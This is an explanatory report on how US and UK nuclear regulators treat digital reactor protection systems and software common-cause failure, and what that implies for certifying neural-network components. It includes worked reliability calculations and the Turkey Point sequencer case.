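# Nuclear regulation of digital control systems and what it implies for certifying machine-learned components

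## Reactor protection, its regulators and learned components

Automatic equipment in a nuclear power plant keeps the reactor running steadily and shuts it down when something goes wrong. For decades this equipment was analogue, with meters, relays and amplifiers wired together to do one job each. Plant owners have since replaced much of it with computers, and from the early 1990s nuclear regulators have had to decide what evidence would justify trusting software with a reactor. Their requirements are among the strictest in any industry. The same question now arises for learned components, which are parts of a system (usually neural networks) whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote.

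### Control and protection

A control system keeps the plant at its operating point during normal operation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives examples in a training manual on boiling-water reactors. One control system lets operators move the control rods, another changes power by varying the speed of the pumps that drive water through the core, and a third keeps the water in the reactor vessel at the right level.

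A protection system detects a dangerous plant condition and shuts the reactor down, or starts safety equipment such as emergency cooling. Engineers call an automatic shutdown a trip. The NRC's *Instrumentation and Control Systems*, a training chapter on a Mitsubishi reactor design called the US-APWR, describes how a trip works. When a measured quantity such as coolant pressure or flow nears its limit, the protection system opens a set of circuit breakers. That cuts the current to the coils of the control rod drives, and the rods drop into the core under their own weight. Losing power to the coils would also drop the rods, so this hardware fails towards shutdown.

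The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), a proposed rule, repeats the long-standing definition of the protection system as all the devices and circuits from the sensors to the input terminals of the actuation device. The NRC's *Reactor Trip System*, part of the plan its reviewers use, includes software and firmware as well as hardware. A neural network that only cleaned up a sensor signal before it reached the trip logic would therefore be part of the protection system.

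A fault in a control system upsets the plant and so creates a demand on the protection system, while a fault in the protection system may go unnoticed until a demand comes. If upsets call for a trip once a year, and the protection system fails on one demand in 10,000, an upset goes unprotected about once in 10,000 years. This calculation holds only if the upset and the protection failure have separate causes. A fault in a shared sensor or program could cause both at once, so US regulations devote General Design Criterion 24 to separating protection from control.

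### Redundant channels and the failures they cover

Any sensor or computer can break, so a protection system has several channels, each a separate path from sensor to action. The US-APWR has four for nearly every quantity that can trip the reactor. Each channel compares its own reading with a setpoint and, if the reading is past it, sends a partial trip signal to the other three. The reactor trips when at least two channels are in partial trip on the same quantity, a rule called two-out-of-four voting.

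EDF and AREVA's *Class 1 Instrumentation and Control systems* (2012), part of the safety report for the EPR reactor in the UK, explains that four channels are used so that the system can tolerate one failure while another channel is down for maintenance, and still keep false trips rare. With only three channels, if one were in maintenance and another failed, the remaining channel could not provide the two votes needed to trip the reactor. Designers could let any one channel trip the reactor during maintenance, but then one faulty sensor would shut the plant down unnecessarily.

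Suppose each of the four channels has a probability p of failing to respond when it should, and the channels fail independently. The two-out-of-four vote then misses a needed trip only if three or four channels fail, which has probability 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴. For p = 0.01, that is about 4 in a million. With one channel out for maintenance and two of the other three needed for a trip, the probability rises to 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 3 in 10,000. The vote also reduces false trips. If each channel has a 1% chance of showing a false signal at a given moment, the vote has about a 0.06% chance of tripping the reactor wrongly, compared with about 4% if any one channel could trip it.

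The p in these sums stands for random failure, such as a resistor burning out or a connector corroding. These failures happen unpredictably and usually in one unit at a time. Engineers can count them over many units and years to get a rate, λ. If technicians test a channel every T hours, it spends on average a fraction λT/2 of its life broken without anyone knowing. One failure per 100,000 hours and a test every 2,000 hours gives the 0.01 used above. EDF and AREVA decide how often to test from reliability predictions for the parts tested.

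Systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design or implementation, and it recurs whenever the triggering condition recurs. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. A periodic test will find a burnt-out resistor, but it will reveal a software fault only if it happens to include the triggering condition. Four channels that run the same program can also fail together, which is called a common-cause failure, and the calculations above then no longer apply.

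### Safety classes and the move to digital equipment

How much evidence a regulator wants depends on the equipment's role in safety. UK practice sorts functions into Category A (a principal role in nuclear safety), Category B (a significant contribution) and Category C (other safety functions), and equipment into matching Classes 1 to 3. The EPR's protection system is Class 1 because it performs Category A functions. Where functions of different classes share a component, EDF and AREVA assign it to the highest class involved, and signals from higher-class functions override those from lower-class ones.

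US practice mainly divides equipment into safety-related and non-safety-related. In the US-APWR, the protection system is safety-related and the normal control system is not. The same neural network would therefore have to meet very different requirements depending on which system the plant's owner put it in.

Purdue University, which runs a small research reactor called PUR-1, traces the dials, knobs and other analogue technology of US reactors back to the 1960s. Owners had reason to replace it because manufacturers stopped making the parts and technicians had to keep correcting analogue settings that drifted. A computer can test itself continuously, calculate quantities that no single sensor measures, and send many signals down one optical fibre. SlashGear's *The US' First Digital Nuclear Reactor Is Carrying Out 'First-Of-A-Kind Experiments'* (2026), which covers the work at PUR-1, notes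 that digital parts could also be easier to upgrade. In a safety system, though, each upgrade could introduce a fault. Digital systems also depend on software, which can fail in a way that redundancy does not cover. The designers of the US-APWR made nearly all its instrumentation digital but kept one analogue backup in case a common-cause failure disabled the rest.

### Rules in the United States, goals in the United Kingdom

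The NRC works mainly from rules and from standards that it has endorsed. Its review plan for instrumentation first lists 10 CFR 50.55a(h), the regulation on protection and safety systems, which incorporates by reference certain standards of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and so makes them legally binding. The plan then lists the general design criteria, the Commission's policy papers, the regulatory guides, and the technical positions that staff reviewers apply. A standard that the NRC only endorses in a regulatory guide is one acceptable way of meeting a requirement, and an applicant may propose another.

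The criteria are broad. Criterion 13, as the NRC summarises it, requires instruments that monitor the plant over the ranges expected in normal operation and in accidents, as appropriate to ensure adequate safety. Most of the detail comes from the standards, which change slowly. The regulation still cited the 1991 edition of IEEE 603, the NRC's main standard for safety systems, when the NRC proposed in December 2025 to adopt the 2018 edition. A much larger revision is also under way. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported a 553-page proposal to rewrite reactor licensing.

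The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) starts from a general duty in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". ONR calls such duties goal-based because they usually leave the operator free to choose how to meet them. Inspectors more often speak of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* applies the same tests to both phrases. In practice, an operator must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

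The operator makes its argument in a safety case, ONR's term for all the documentation that demonstrates high standards of nuclear safety, or any part of it that the operator submits. According to ONR, Condition 23 of the nuclear site licence requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and Conditions 14 and 15 require arrangements for producing safety cases and reviewing them periodically. The government has recently tried to make this process more efficient. The energy department's *Ways of working* set out nine principles for applying ALARP, which ONR welcomed in *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026). The principles still rest on the premise that those who create risks are responsible for managing them.

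The American and British approaches differ in degree. American applicants may depart from an endorsed method, and British applicants also rely on standards. EDF and AREVA, for example, wrote the requirements for the EPR's protection system to comply with an international standard, IEC 61513. An American applicant whose new technology fits no endorsed standard can't use the usual route and has to persuade the regulator's staff that another method is good enough. A British applicant has to build an argument in any case, so the lack of a standard changes the process less, though it leaves applicant and regulator with less agreed good practice to cite.

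### Neural networks, frozen and still learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It can be written as y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as twenty sensor readings; y is the output, such as an estimate of how close the fuel is to overheating; and θ is the set of parameters. The network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear rule to the sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next.

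Training is the process that sets θ. In supervised learning the developer has n examples, each an input xᵢ with its right answer yᵢ, and an algorithm adjusts θ in small steps to reduce the average error

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far an output lies from the right answer. Reinforcement learning dispenses with right answers. The developer supplies a reward function, and the algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. In either case the developer should then measure performance on test data that played no part in training. At no point does an engineer choose the individual values in θ.

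Most developers stop there and freeze the network, keeping θ fixed, so the software that goes into service is the software they tested. Given the same input, a frozen network computes the same output. (Chat assistants are usually frozen too, but their answers vary because the software around the network picks words partly at random.) A frozen network's errors are therefore systematic failures in the sense above. If it gives a wrong answer for some combination of sensor readings, it will give the same wrong answer whenever that combination recurs, and so will all four copies if it runs in four channels.

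A continuously learning network keeps adjusting its parameters θ using data it receives in service. This could be useful because plants age, and a network trained on last decade's pumps may slowly go out of date. But the adjustments change the function the network computes, so tests run last month were of a different function. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for ONR by the British safety consultancy Adelard, concludes that justifying such a system would require showing that every possible change in its behaviour is safe. Adelard judges this likely to be infeasible in most cases and assumes pre-trained systems in the rest of its analysis. An owner can still update a frozen network by retraining it offline, but that is a modification, which someone can assess before it goes into the plant.

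### What learned components do in plants today

A learned component could take any of four roles in a plant. It could inform people by finding or summarising records, advise them on a diagnosis or a course of action, control some part of the plant within limits, or perform a protection function. As of late 2026, learned components are widely used only to inform.

That use has spread fast. According to IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), AI tools were offered to nearly all of the 94 US reactors during the year and accepted at most of them. The tools mainly help with paperwork. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes one of them, NIVA, which the Californian company Atomic Canyon released in August after a six-month pilot. It answers plain-language questions from regulatory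 guides and industry standards, and it searches records of past operating experience. The company had trained the underlying search models on more than 53 million pages of NRC documents. An earlier Atomic Canyon product was introduced at California's Diablo Canyon plant in 2024 with the goal of cutting document searches from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*. IEEE Spectrum found that NIVA and Nuclearn's competing tool report to humans and are kept well away from plant operations.

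The distinction between informing and advising is not sharp, however. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes NIVA as an aid to decision-making and problem-solving as well as search, and Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting assistant. An engineer who acts on a retrieved record relies on the network having found the right one. Tools that explicitly advise operators are mostly at the research stage. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes one from Argonne National Laboratory, which combines a fault-diagnosis program with generative AI to explain the diagnosis in clear language.

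Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes an experiment on PUR-1, Purdue's low-power reactor in Indiana. The team first showed that an ordinary automatic control loop, linked to the reactor from Idaho through a cloud service, could adjust its power by moving an auxiliary control rod. They then added a model trained by reinforcement learning to make the loop more autonomous. The loop's task was to smooth out small fluctuations in power, and nobody on site moved the rods by hand. The reactor's own safety systems stayed in place throughout and could overrule the loop. This is evidence that a learned component can make small adjustments to a small reactor's power for the length of an experiment. It is little evidence of how such a component would perform over years in a power plant, and none about its use in protection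 systems, which the experimenters deliberately left alone.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a learned component performing a safety function in an operating reactor. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) covers a Chinese Academy of Sciences plan, not yet carried out, for AI to control reactors from design through decommissioning. By contrast, in IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the IEEE Spectrum article, Atomic Canyon head Trey Lauderdale expects people to stay involved in running nuclear plants for a very long time and does not want a machine making decisions that could affect operations.

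## How one software fault can defeat every redundant channel

Redundant channels usually run copies of the same program, and their sensors all measure the same plant. An undetected software fault and a plant condition that triggers it are therefore enough to cause a common-cause failure (CCF), in which all the channels fail together.

### From hidden fault to missed trip

In a hypothetical protection system, four redundant channels run the same program, which trips the reactor when coolant pressure falls too fast. The program stores the rate of fall, in pascals per second, as a signed 16-bit number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Normal pressure changes and periodic tests never come close to that limit, so the fault goes unnoticed for years. Then a large pipe breaks and the pressure falls by 40,000 pascals per second. All four sensors measure this correctly, but in each channel the stored number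 wraps round to −25,536, and the program calculates that the pressure is rising. No channel sends a partial trip signal. The two-out-of-four vote can't correct this, because all four channels make the same error.

*Protecting Against Digital Common-Cause Failure* (2010), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), explains why engineers worry less about common-cause failure in hardware than in software. Corrosion and wear develop slowly, so maintenance staff should find them before they disable several channels. A software fault causes trouble without such warning, and only under particular conditions, usually ones the designer did not anticipate. EPRI adds that developers can rigorously rule out some classes of fault, but in most cases cannot prove a program free of errors.

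Redundancy itself helps trigger a shared software fault in every channel. Rolland and Schneider (2022) point out in *Lessons Learned in PRA Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* that channels with working sensors should receive similar inputs at about the same time. The redundancy is defeated if all the channels are out of action when the plant needs them, even if they failed at different times.

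### The beta factor

Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. It starts from a channel's probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the channel fails to act when needed, and splits it in two. A fraction β comes from causes that disable all the channels together, and the rest is independent. For four channels of pfd Q under a two-out-of-four vote, the system's pfd is approximately

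βQ + 4[(1 − β)Q]³.

The first term is the chance of a shared failure and the second is the chance that three channels fail separately.

With Q = 10⁻³ and fully independent channels (β = 0), the system's pfd is about 4 × 10⁻⁹. If 5% of failures have a shared cause, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the second about 3.4 × 10⁻⁹, so the system fails on about one demand in 20,000, some 12,500 times as often. The four-channel system is then only 20 times less likely to fail than a single channel, and a fifth or sixth channel would make almost no difference. Designers would have to cut β to about 4 in a million to bring the shared term down to the size of the independent one.

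So the answer depends almost entirely on β, which analysts rarely have the data to measure. Rolland and Schneider built a risk model of a digital safety system at a US plant and took their hardware values of β from a method in an international standard, IEC 61508. They judged the results too pessimistic because the model assumes that a shared cause always disables every train (redundant set of safety equipment). For software, they used a single event that fails the whole system instead of β.

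Suppose that each of four redundant channels has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³, and that a tenth of this comes from a software fault present in all four. Suppose also that 5% of the remaining failures, which are hardware failures, have a shared cause. The system's pfd is then 10⁻⁴ + 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The software fault causes more than two-thirds of the system's failures, even though it causes a tenth of the failures in any one channel.

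### The Turkey Point load sequencers

A well-documented case is Turkey Point, a plant in Florida. Its load sequencers start emergency pumps and fans in a set order so that they don't all draw power at once. In late 1991 the owner, Florida Power & Light, put two sequencers into service in each of Units 3 and 4, and all four contained the same logic. The NRC's *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic* (1995) contains the owner's account of what went wrong.

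On 3 November 1994, Unit 3 was at full power and Unit 4 was shut down for refuelling. Staff were testing Unit 4's safety injection signal, which is meant to start the pumps that force emergency cooling water into the reactor. One of Unit 3's sequencers should have responded by starting its pump. An indicator light showed that the signal had arrived, but the pump did not start.

The cause was a self-test that ran continuously in a cycle of sixteen steps of about an hour each. During some steps, the software blocked the sequencer's outputs so that the test would not start real equipment. A real emergency signal should have stopped the test and cleared the block. But in five of the steps, a real signal that arrived 15 seconds or more into the step stopped the test without clearing the block. The block stayed on because the test signal had set a latch, and the real signal arrived before the test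 signal cleared and held the latch in place.

While its self-test was on, each sequencer was unreliable for about five hours in every sixteen. It had a 4 in 16 chance of failing to respond to a safety injection signal from its own train, and a 1 in 16 chance of failing to respond to one from the other unit. The fault mattered only in accidents where the plant still had offsite power.

All four sequencers had the fault, but they would not necessarily have failed together, because the trigger depended partly on where each one was in its test cycle. If a unit's two sequencers had run their tests in step, both would have been blocked in a quarter of emergencies, compared with one-sixteenth if their cycles had been unrelated. Two independent sequencers with ordinary hardware failure rates would have failed together far less often than in either case.

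The logic designer and an independent verifier had both overlooked how the test could interact with real signals, and the testers did not try real signals at every step of the self-test. Outside consultants later criticised the owner for relying almost completely on testing, and thought that more analysis of the requirements and design would have improved the chance of finding the flaw. NRC inspectors treated the failure to perform, review and test the 1991 change adequately as an apparent violation. Staff had also missed a clue earlier in 1994, when another pump failed to start and they put it down to an intermittent failure they couldn't reproduce. Once they understood the logic, they could reproduce the failure at will on a simulator.

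The search for a repair turned up two more faults. One could stop a containment spray pump from starting automatically if a pressure signal arrived within a particular window of about 60 milliseconds. The other could leave part of the emergency electrical supply disconnected if a safety injection signal came between 15.5 and 16 seconds after a loss of outside power. Testers would be unlikely to hit either window by chance.

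No real accident occurred that needed the sequencers while they had these faults, and operators could have started the pumps by hand. The owner ran six control-room crews through simulated accidents with failed sequencers. In the scenarios that the self-test fault could affect, the slowest crew took 3 minutes 15 seconds to start everything, compared with the roughly four minutes allowed in the analysis of the largest pipe break. The owner estimated that the fault raised the frequency of core damage by about 2 in a million per year, or 3.2%, even if all four self-tests ran in step. The estimate is this low largely because the owner counted on the operators, who did not depend on the faulty logic.

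### What operating experience has counted

Several organisations have searched event reports for digital failures. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (June 2026) reviews earlier surveys by EPRI and Brookhaven National Laboratory. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) report a newer US search in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Computer-based Systems Important to Safety (COMPSIS) Project* (2012) draws on an international database.

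| Survey | Period | Digital events studied | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, safety systems | 1987–2006 | 49 | 27 involved a defect common to redundant channels; no actual CCF of a whole system; one potential CCF linked to software |
| EPRI, other systems | 1987–2006 | 273 | 77 involved a common defect |
| Brookhaven | 2005–2016 | 97 | 18 potential or confirmed CCFs |
| Liu and colleagues | 2016–2023 | 43 | 20 related to software |
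| OECD Nuclear Energy Agency | to 2011 | 40 of 99 collected | Weak requirements were among the most significant contributors |

The one potential software case in EPRI's survey was a self-test that could have blocked safety injection, which matches the Turkey Point case. The survey suggests that shared defects are frequent in safety systems but seldom, if ever, disable a whole system at once.

Even EPRI's count of zero actual failures depends on which events it included. In a December 1993 letter, the NRC described how both diesel load sequencers at a Duquesne Light plant failed after voltage spikes upset their digital timers. It called the event significant because a common cause had disabled multiple trains. EPRI fully evaluated only 322 of the 504 events it found, so this one may have been outside its sample or may not have met its definition.

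These counts can't yet be used to estimate a failure probability. According to Liu and colleagues, the reports do not consistently state how many devices were in use, for how long, or how often they were needed. In a broader industry database that they also searched, 109 of 178 software-related events had no known cause. Real demands on safety systems are also rare. Suppose that 100 reactors each needed one trip a year for 20 years, and that a software fault defeated every channel on one demand in 10,000. The expected number of such failures would be 0.2, so most likely none would occur in that time.

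### Whether the risk is small enough to discount

The US industry thinks regulators give software common cause failure too much weight. Campbell (2022) made this argument for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*. He objected that the NRC assumes the failure will happen and that the only remedy it accepts is diversity, meaning a different way of performing the function. That policy dates from the early 1990s, when nuclear plants had little digital experience and few standards for software. Both have since grown, and other industries use digital equipment widely for safety. Campbell also cited a utility that upgraded its feedwater and turbine controls to digital and cut the reactor trips associated with those systems by 74% to 95%.

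The figures for trips are good evidence about control systems, which run all the time and reveal their faults quickly, but much weaker evidence about a protection system that goes months or years without a demand. Campbell's better argument is that if engineers build two different systems to meet the same wrong requirement, both will be wrong.

In *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2022), Bao, Zhang and colleagues tried to calculate the risk by modelling a digital system that starts safety equipment. They found a failure probability of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, against 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ in the original plant model, and software CCF did not significantly affect the result. The new system had four divisions and the original had two, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of digital equipment from that of extra redundancy. Where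 test data are scarce, the team has to infer the chance of a software failure from the chance of human error during development. In its review, the NRC criticised an earlier report on these methods for using assumed data, including a hypothetical range for β, which limits that report's value in licensing.

Rolland and Schneider found nearly the opposite. In their model, software failure contributed significantly to the risk from the system, though they considered their treatment conservative. The two teams modelled different systems, but their differing assumptions about software probably explain much of the disagreement.

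The evidence supports calling software common-cause failure (CCF) rare in carefully developed safety systems, but doesn't show that it is rare enough to ignore. In the model by Bao and colleagues, the chance that the control rods fail to drop for a shared mechanical reason is about 1.2 in a million. Software CCF would have to be much less likely than that to be negligible in a reactor trip, and a few thousand recorded demands are too few to establish that. The NRC still requires applicants to analyse it.

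### The same network in four channels

Suppose that each of the four channels contains a copy of one trained, frozen neural network. The network uses twenty sensor readings to estimate how close the fuel is to overheating, as a percentage margin, and the channel calls for a trip when the estimate falls below 10%. The copies have identical parameters, or weights, so their estimates differ only because of sensor noise. That noise may split the vote when the estimate is close to 10%, but it won't help if the network is badly wrong. If the true margin is 5% and the network estimates about 20%, the four channels might give 19%, 20%, 20% and 21%. None of them would call for a trip, and their agreement would reassure an operator who saw the four figures.

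For errors of this kind β is close to 1, so four copies are little better than one.

Such errors are also most likely in the conditions that a protection system exists to handle. Training reduces the average error over all examples, so a kind of example that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data has little influence on the result. Where no similar examples exist, the data do little to determine the output. Reactors spend nearly all their time in normal operation, and an accident can produce combinations of pressure, temperature and flow that rarely appear in plant records.

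A network can have high overall accuracy and still have a high probability of failure on demand (pfd). Suppose a developer tests the network on a million plant records, of which 100 come from accidents that need a trip. The network misses five of those and gets everything else right. Its error rate is 5 in a million, but its pfd is 5 in 100, because only the accidents count as demands. If the same network runs in all four channels, the system's pfd is still about 5%.

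Developers can give accidents more weight in training, or generate thousands of them on a simulator. This should help with the accidents that engineers think to simulate, to the extent that the simulator is accurate. An accident that nobody simulated will still be missing from the training data. Conventional software can also go wrong in conditions its designers did not foresee, but a simple rule such as "trip if the pressure is below this value" gives the intended answer at any pressure, including those the plant has never reached.

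A frozen network's errors are systematic failures, and they resemble those of ordinary software in most of the ways that matter for redundancy, but they are harder to find and repair. At Turkey Point, engineers traced the failure to one piece of latching logic, listed the test steps it affected, and showed that the sequencers worked properly with the self-test switched off. A network's wrong answer comes from many parameters acting together, so there is no single faulty line to correct, and adjusting the parameters to fix one answer may change others. Engineers would also struggle to list the inputs that produce wrong answers. Twenty sensors with only ten possible levels each give 10²⁰ combinations. A conventional program may face just as many, but engineers can usually use its written rules to group them into a manageable number of cases.

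A fault in a neural network is also harder to define. The Turkey Point logic broke a clear requirement that a real signal should clear the block. A network that fails in a rare accident may still have met its training goal of a very low average error. The closest parallel in ordinary software is a wrong or missing requirement, a weakness that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency often found. For a network, the choice of training examples largely takes the place of written requirements, so a gap in the examples can have the same effect as a missing requirement.

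The network's errors may be less serious than the fault at Turkey Point, where the blocked sequencer sent no start signal at all. A small error, such as an estimate that is two percentage points too high, does no harm if the designer has left enough margin in the trip setting.

The industry's argument for giving software common-cause failure less weight is much weaker for neural networks. The argument assumes that developers find and remove faults, so a short, well-tested program may have none left that matter. But developers normally expect a trained network to keep making some errors. If every channel runs the same network, safety depends on how often the network mishandles a real demand.

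## The US requirement to analyse and survive common-cause failure

Since 1993 the NRC has required applicants to assume that a protection system's software contains a shared fault and to show that the plant would survive it, because nobody can prove that no such fault exists. Regulators were concerned about common-cause failures before protection systems used software. According to the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), the agency's predecessor asked reactor manufacturers in 1969 to search their designs for them. The general design criteria followed in 1971, and Criterion 22 requires designers to use techniques such as functional diversity "to the extent practical" to prevent loss of the protection function.

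By the early 1990s vendors were designing a new generation of reactors around digital equipment. In April 1993 NRC staff proposed a policy in a paper, SECY-93-087. The Commission, which heads the agency, replied in July with a staff requirements memorandum, SRM-SECY-93-087. US practice is still based on that memorandum.

### The four points of the 1993 policy

The memorandum, whose text the NRC reproduced in slides for a 2022 meeting, makes four points:

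1. The applicant must assess the defence in depth and diversity of the proposed system, to show that it has dealt adequately with vulnerabilities to common-cause failure.
2. The applicant must analyse each postulated common-cause failure for each event in the plant's accident analysis, using best-estimate methods, and show enough diversity for each event.
3. If the failure could disable a safety function, the applicant must provide a diverse means of performing that function or a different one, and document why the same failure is unlikely to affect it.
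4. The main control room must have displays and controls, independent of the safety computers and diverse from them, that let operators start the critical safety functions by hand.

The Commission softened its staff's proposal. It classed common-cause failures as beyond the design basis, meaning possible but too unlikely for designers to consider in full, so applicants could analyse them with realistic assumptions rather than pessimistic ones. It removed the requirement that the control-room backup be safety-grade and turned a demand for hardwired controls into general guidance. An applicant therefore has to assume that the failure happens while treating it as improbable, which is reasonable if the failure is rare but nobody can estimate its probability.

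### Working through a D3 analysis

NRC reviewers judge the resulting defence-in-depth and diversity (D3) analysis against Branch Technical Position 7-19, the 2024 guidance cited above, now in its ninth revision. Suppose the owner of a pressurised-water reactor wants a new four-channel protection system in which one program both trips the reactor and starts the emergency cooling pumps.

The applicant first divides the system into blocks. A block is a set of equipment and software, such as a computer or a reusable piece of code, whose internal failures can credibly be expected to stay inside it. If the same block of code serves several functions, a fault in it can disable all of them. Here the applicant has to assume that all four channels fail to trip the reactor and fail to start the pumps. Blocks that are diverse from the failed one may work as designed.

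Next the applicant takes the events in the accident analysis one at a time, with no need to combine them. They range from events that will probably happen during the plant's life, such as the loss of the pumps that feed water to the steam generators, to events that probably won't, such as the break of a large coolant pipe. For each event, analysts calculate what the plant would do with its protection system disabled, starting from realistic power, temperatures and flows and with all unaffected equipment available. Since 2018 the NRC has also accepted the older pessimistic calculations if the plant passes under them.

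The limits depend on the event. After an event expected during the plant's lifetime, any radiation release must stay within 10% of the NRC's dose guideline, and the boundary that holds the coolant must stay intact. After a postulated accident, the release may reach the full guideline value, but both the coolant boundary and the containment must stay intact.

If the results exceed these limits, the applicant needs another way to respond in time, which the plant may already have. Many plants have a separate system for an "anticipated transient without scram" (ATWS), an expected upset in which the reactor fails to trip. The applicant can rely on that system if it responds to the event in question, is of sufficient quality and does not share the fault. In the example, it might respond to the loss of feedwater but not to a pipe break.

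Operators can also be the diverse means. The applicant must show through a human-factors evaluation that the operators could do the job reliably in the time available, and the manual controls should connect downstream of anything the fault could affect. At Turkey Point, the slowest crew in the simulator had only about 45 seconds to spare. If neither existing equipment nor operators will do, the applicant adds a new diverse system, like the analogue backup in the US-APWR. None of these backups has to be safety-related, which makes them cheaper.

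A shared fault could also start equipment when it isn't needed. The NRC has applicants treat such a spurious action as an event in itself, without assuming a second event at the same time. Operators can usually detect it because the equipment is running. Partial action can be worse than none, however, because if only one of two cooling trains starts while the display shows that both have started, operators may take longer to understand the problem than if neither had started.

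In 2020, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) asked the NRC to drop spurious actions from the guidance until it had identified a regulatory basis for them, but the NRC kept them. NEI later asked the NRC to limit the analysis to faults that cause loss of a safety function. The NRC rejected that request too in its *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, because loss of function may not be the only concern in every design.

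### Total failure and plausible error in a neural network

Suppose the four channels instead run copies of the network described earlier, which estimates the fuel's margin to overheating. Most of the D3 analysis stays the same. The applicant assumes that no channel signals a trip, then works out whether the ATWS system, the operators or an analogue backup would protect the fuel. The answer depends on the plant and the backup, so nobody has to know which inputs cause the network to fail, or why. D3 analysis is therefore one of the few parts of nuclear software regulation that can handle a component whose workings nobody can explain.

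The requirement works less well when a network's errors are believable. If all four channels overestimate the margin, the system fails to trip the reactor, a failure the applicant has already assumed. But the matching figures could also mislead the operators, who may be the backup the analysis relies on. The applicant would have to give operators readings that do not pass through the network, and show in a simulator that crews believe those readings when all four channels show something different. Point 4 already requires independent displays, but a crew has to notice the conflict within minutes.

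Wrong actions are harder still to bound. A trip function has only two outputs, so it can fail to trip or trip needlessly, and a needless trip is a familiar event. A network that sets ten valves, each with ten possible positions, can produce 10¹⁰ combinations, not counting the order and timing of the movements. In conventional systems, engineers can often reduce this number by giving each group of valves a separate controller, so that one fault cannot move them all. A network's outputs usually share most of their parameters, which makes the whole network a single block, and the applicant has to assume that every valve could go wrong at once. The designer could instead use several small networks, or use separate equipment to put fixed limits on the outputs.

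The network's failure rate also matters, because the NRC allows realistic assumptions and non-safety backups on the grounds that it considers a digital common-cause failure improbable. By contrast, it requires designers to analyse the failure of a single component within the design basis, since that is likely to happen during the life of the plant. If a plant needed one trip a year, a network that misses 5% of real demands, as in the earlier example, would miss about one trip in 20 years, or three in 60. The Commission's reason for leniency does not apply to a shared failure that the owner should expect to see. The NRC could reasonably ask for pessimistic calculations and a safety-grade backup in that case, although its policy does not address the point.

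### Testing every possible input

An applicant can drop a common-cause failure from the analysis if testing shows that no hidden design fault remains. The NRC requires these tests to cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, across the full range of any analogue signal. They must also exercise every logic path and every change between operating modes, and check that the output is correct in every case.

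A simple device can pass. One with ten on-off inputs has 1,024 (2¹⁰) input combinations. If its output depends only on the current inputs and the previous ones, there are about a million cases, and a computer can run them all quickly.

The network reads twenty sensors. Ten levels for each gave the 10²⁰ combinations mentioned earlier, but real equipment is finer than that. If each signal becomes a 12-bit number, it has 4,096 levels, and the count is

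4,096²⁰ = 2²⁴⁰ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁷².

Testing every combination, at a billion a second, would take about 6 × 10⁵⁵ years. If the network also used each sensor's previous reading, the number of combinations would be squared.

The number of possible input combinations is the obstacle to full testing, and it also rules out conventional software that reads twenty sensors. The NRC accepts that only a few relatively simple digital designs can be fully tested. A very small neural network might have few enough combinations. Three 12-bit inputs give 2³⁶, about 69 billion, which would take some 19 hours to test at a million tests a second. If the network is frozen and has no memory of past inputs, sequences of inputs don't need testing as well.

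The applicant would still need the right answer to all 69 billion cases. If a formula or a simulator can supply them, the owner could probably install the formula, or a table of the simulator's results, instead of the network. The rule about logic paths is also of little use for a network. A tester learns something from following each branch of a conventional program, but a typical network performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the input, so one test runs nearly all of its code and reveals almost nothing about its other answers.

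### Less analysis for less important systems

Early NRC guidance on D3 analysis focused on the systems that trip the reactor and start emergency equipment. A 2018 staff paper explained how to match the analysis to the importance of the system, and Revision 8 of Branch Technical Position 7-19 put this into practice in January 2021. The current guidance has three grades.

| Safety significance | Typical systems | Analysis |
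|---|---|---|
| High | Reactor trip; starting emergency cooling | Detailed D3 analysis |
| Lower | Safety-related support equipment, such as a control-room chiller; control systems that can change reactor power and start an accident | A qualitative assessment may be enough |
| Lowest | Equipment with no direct effect on reactor power or on the barriers that contain radioactivity | A failure analysis may be enough |

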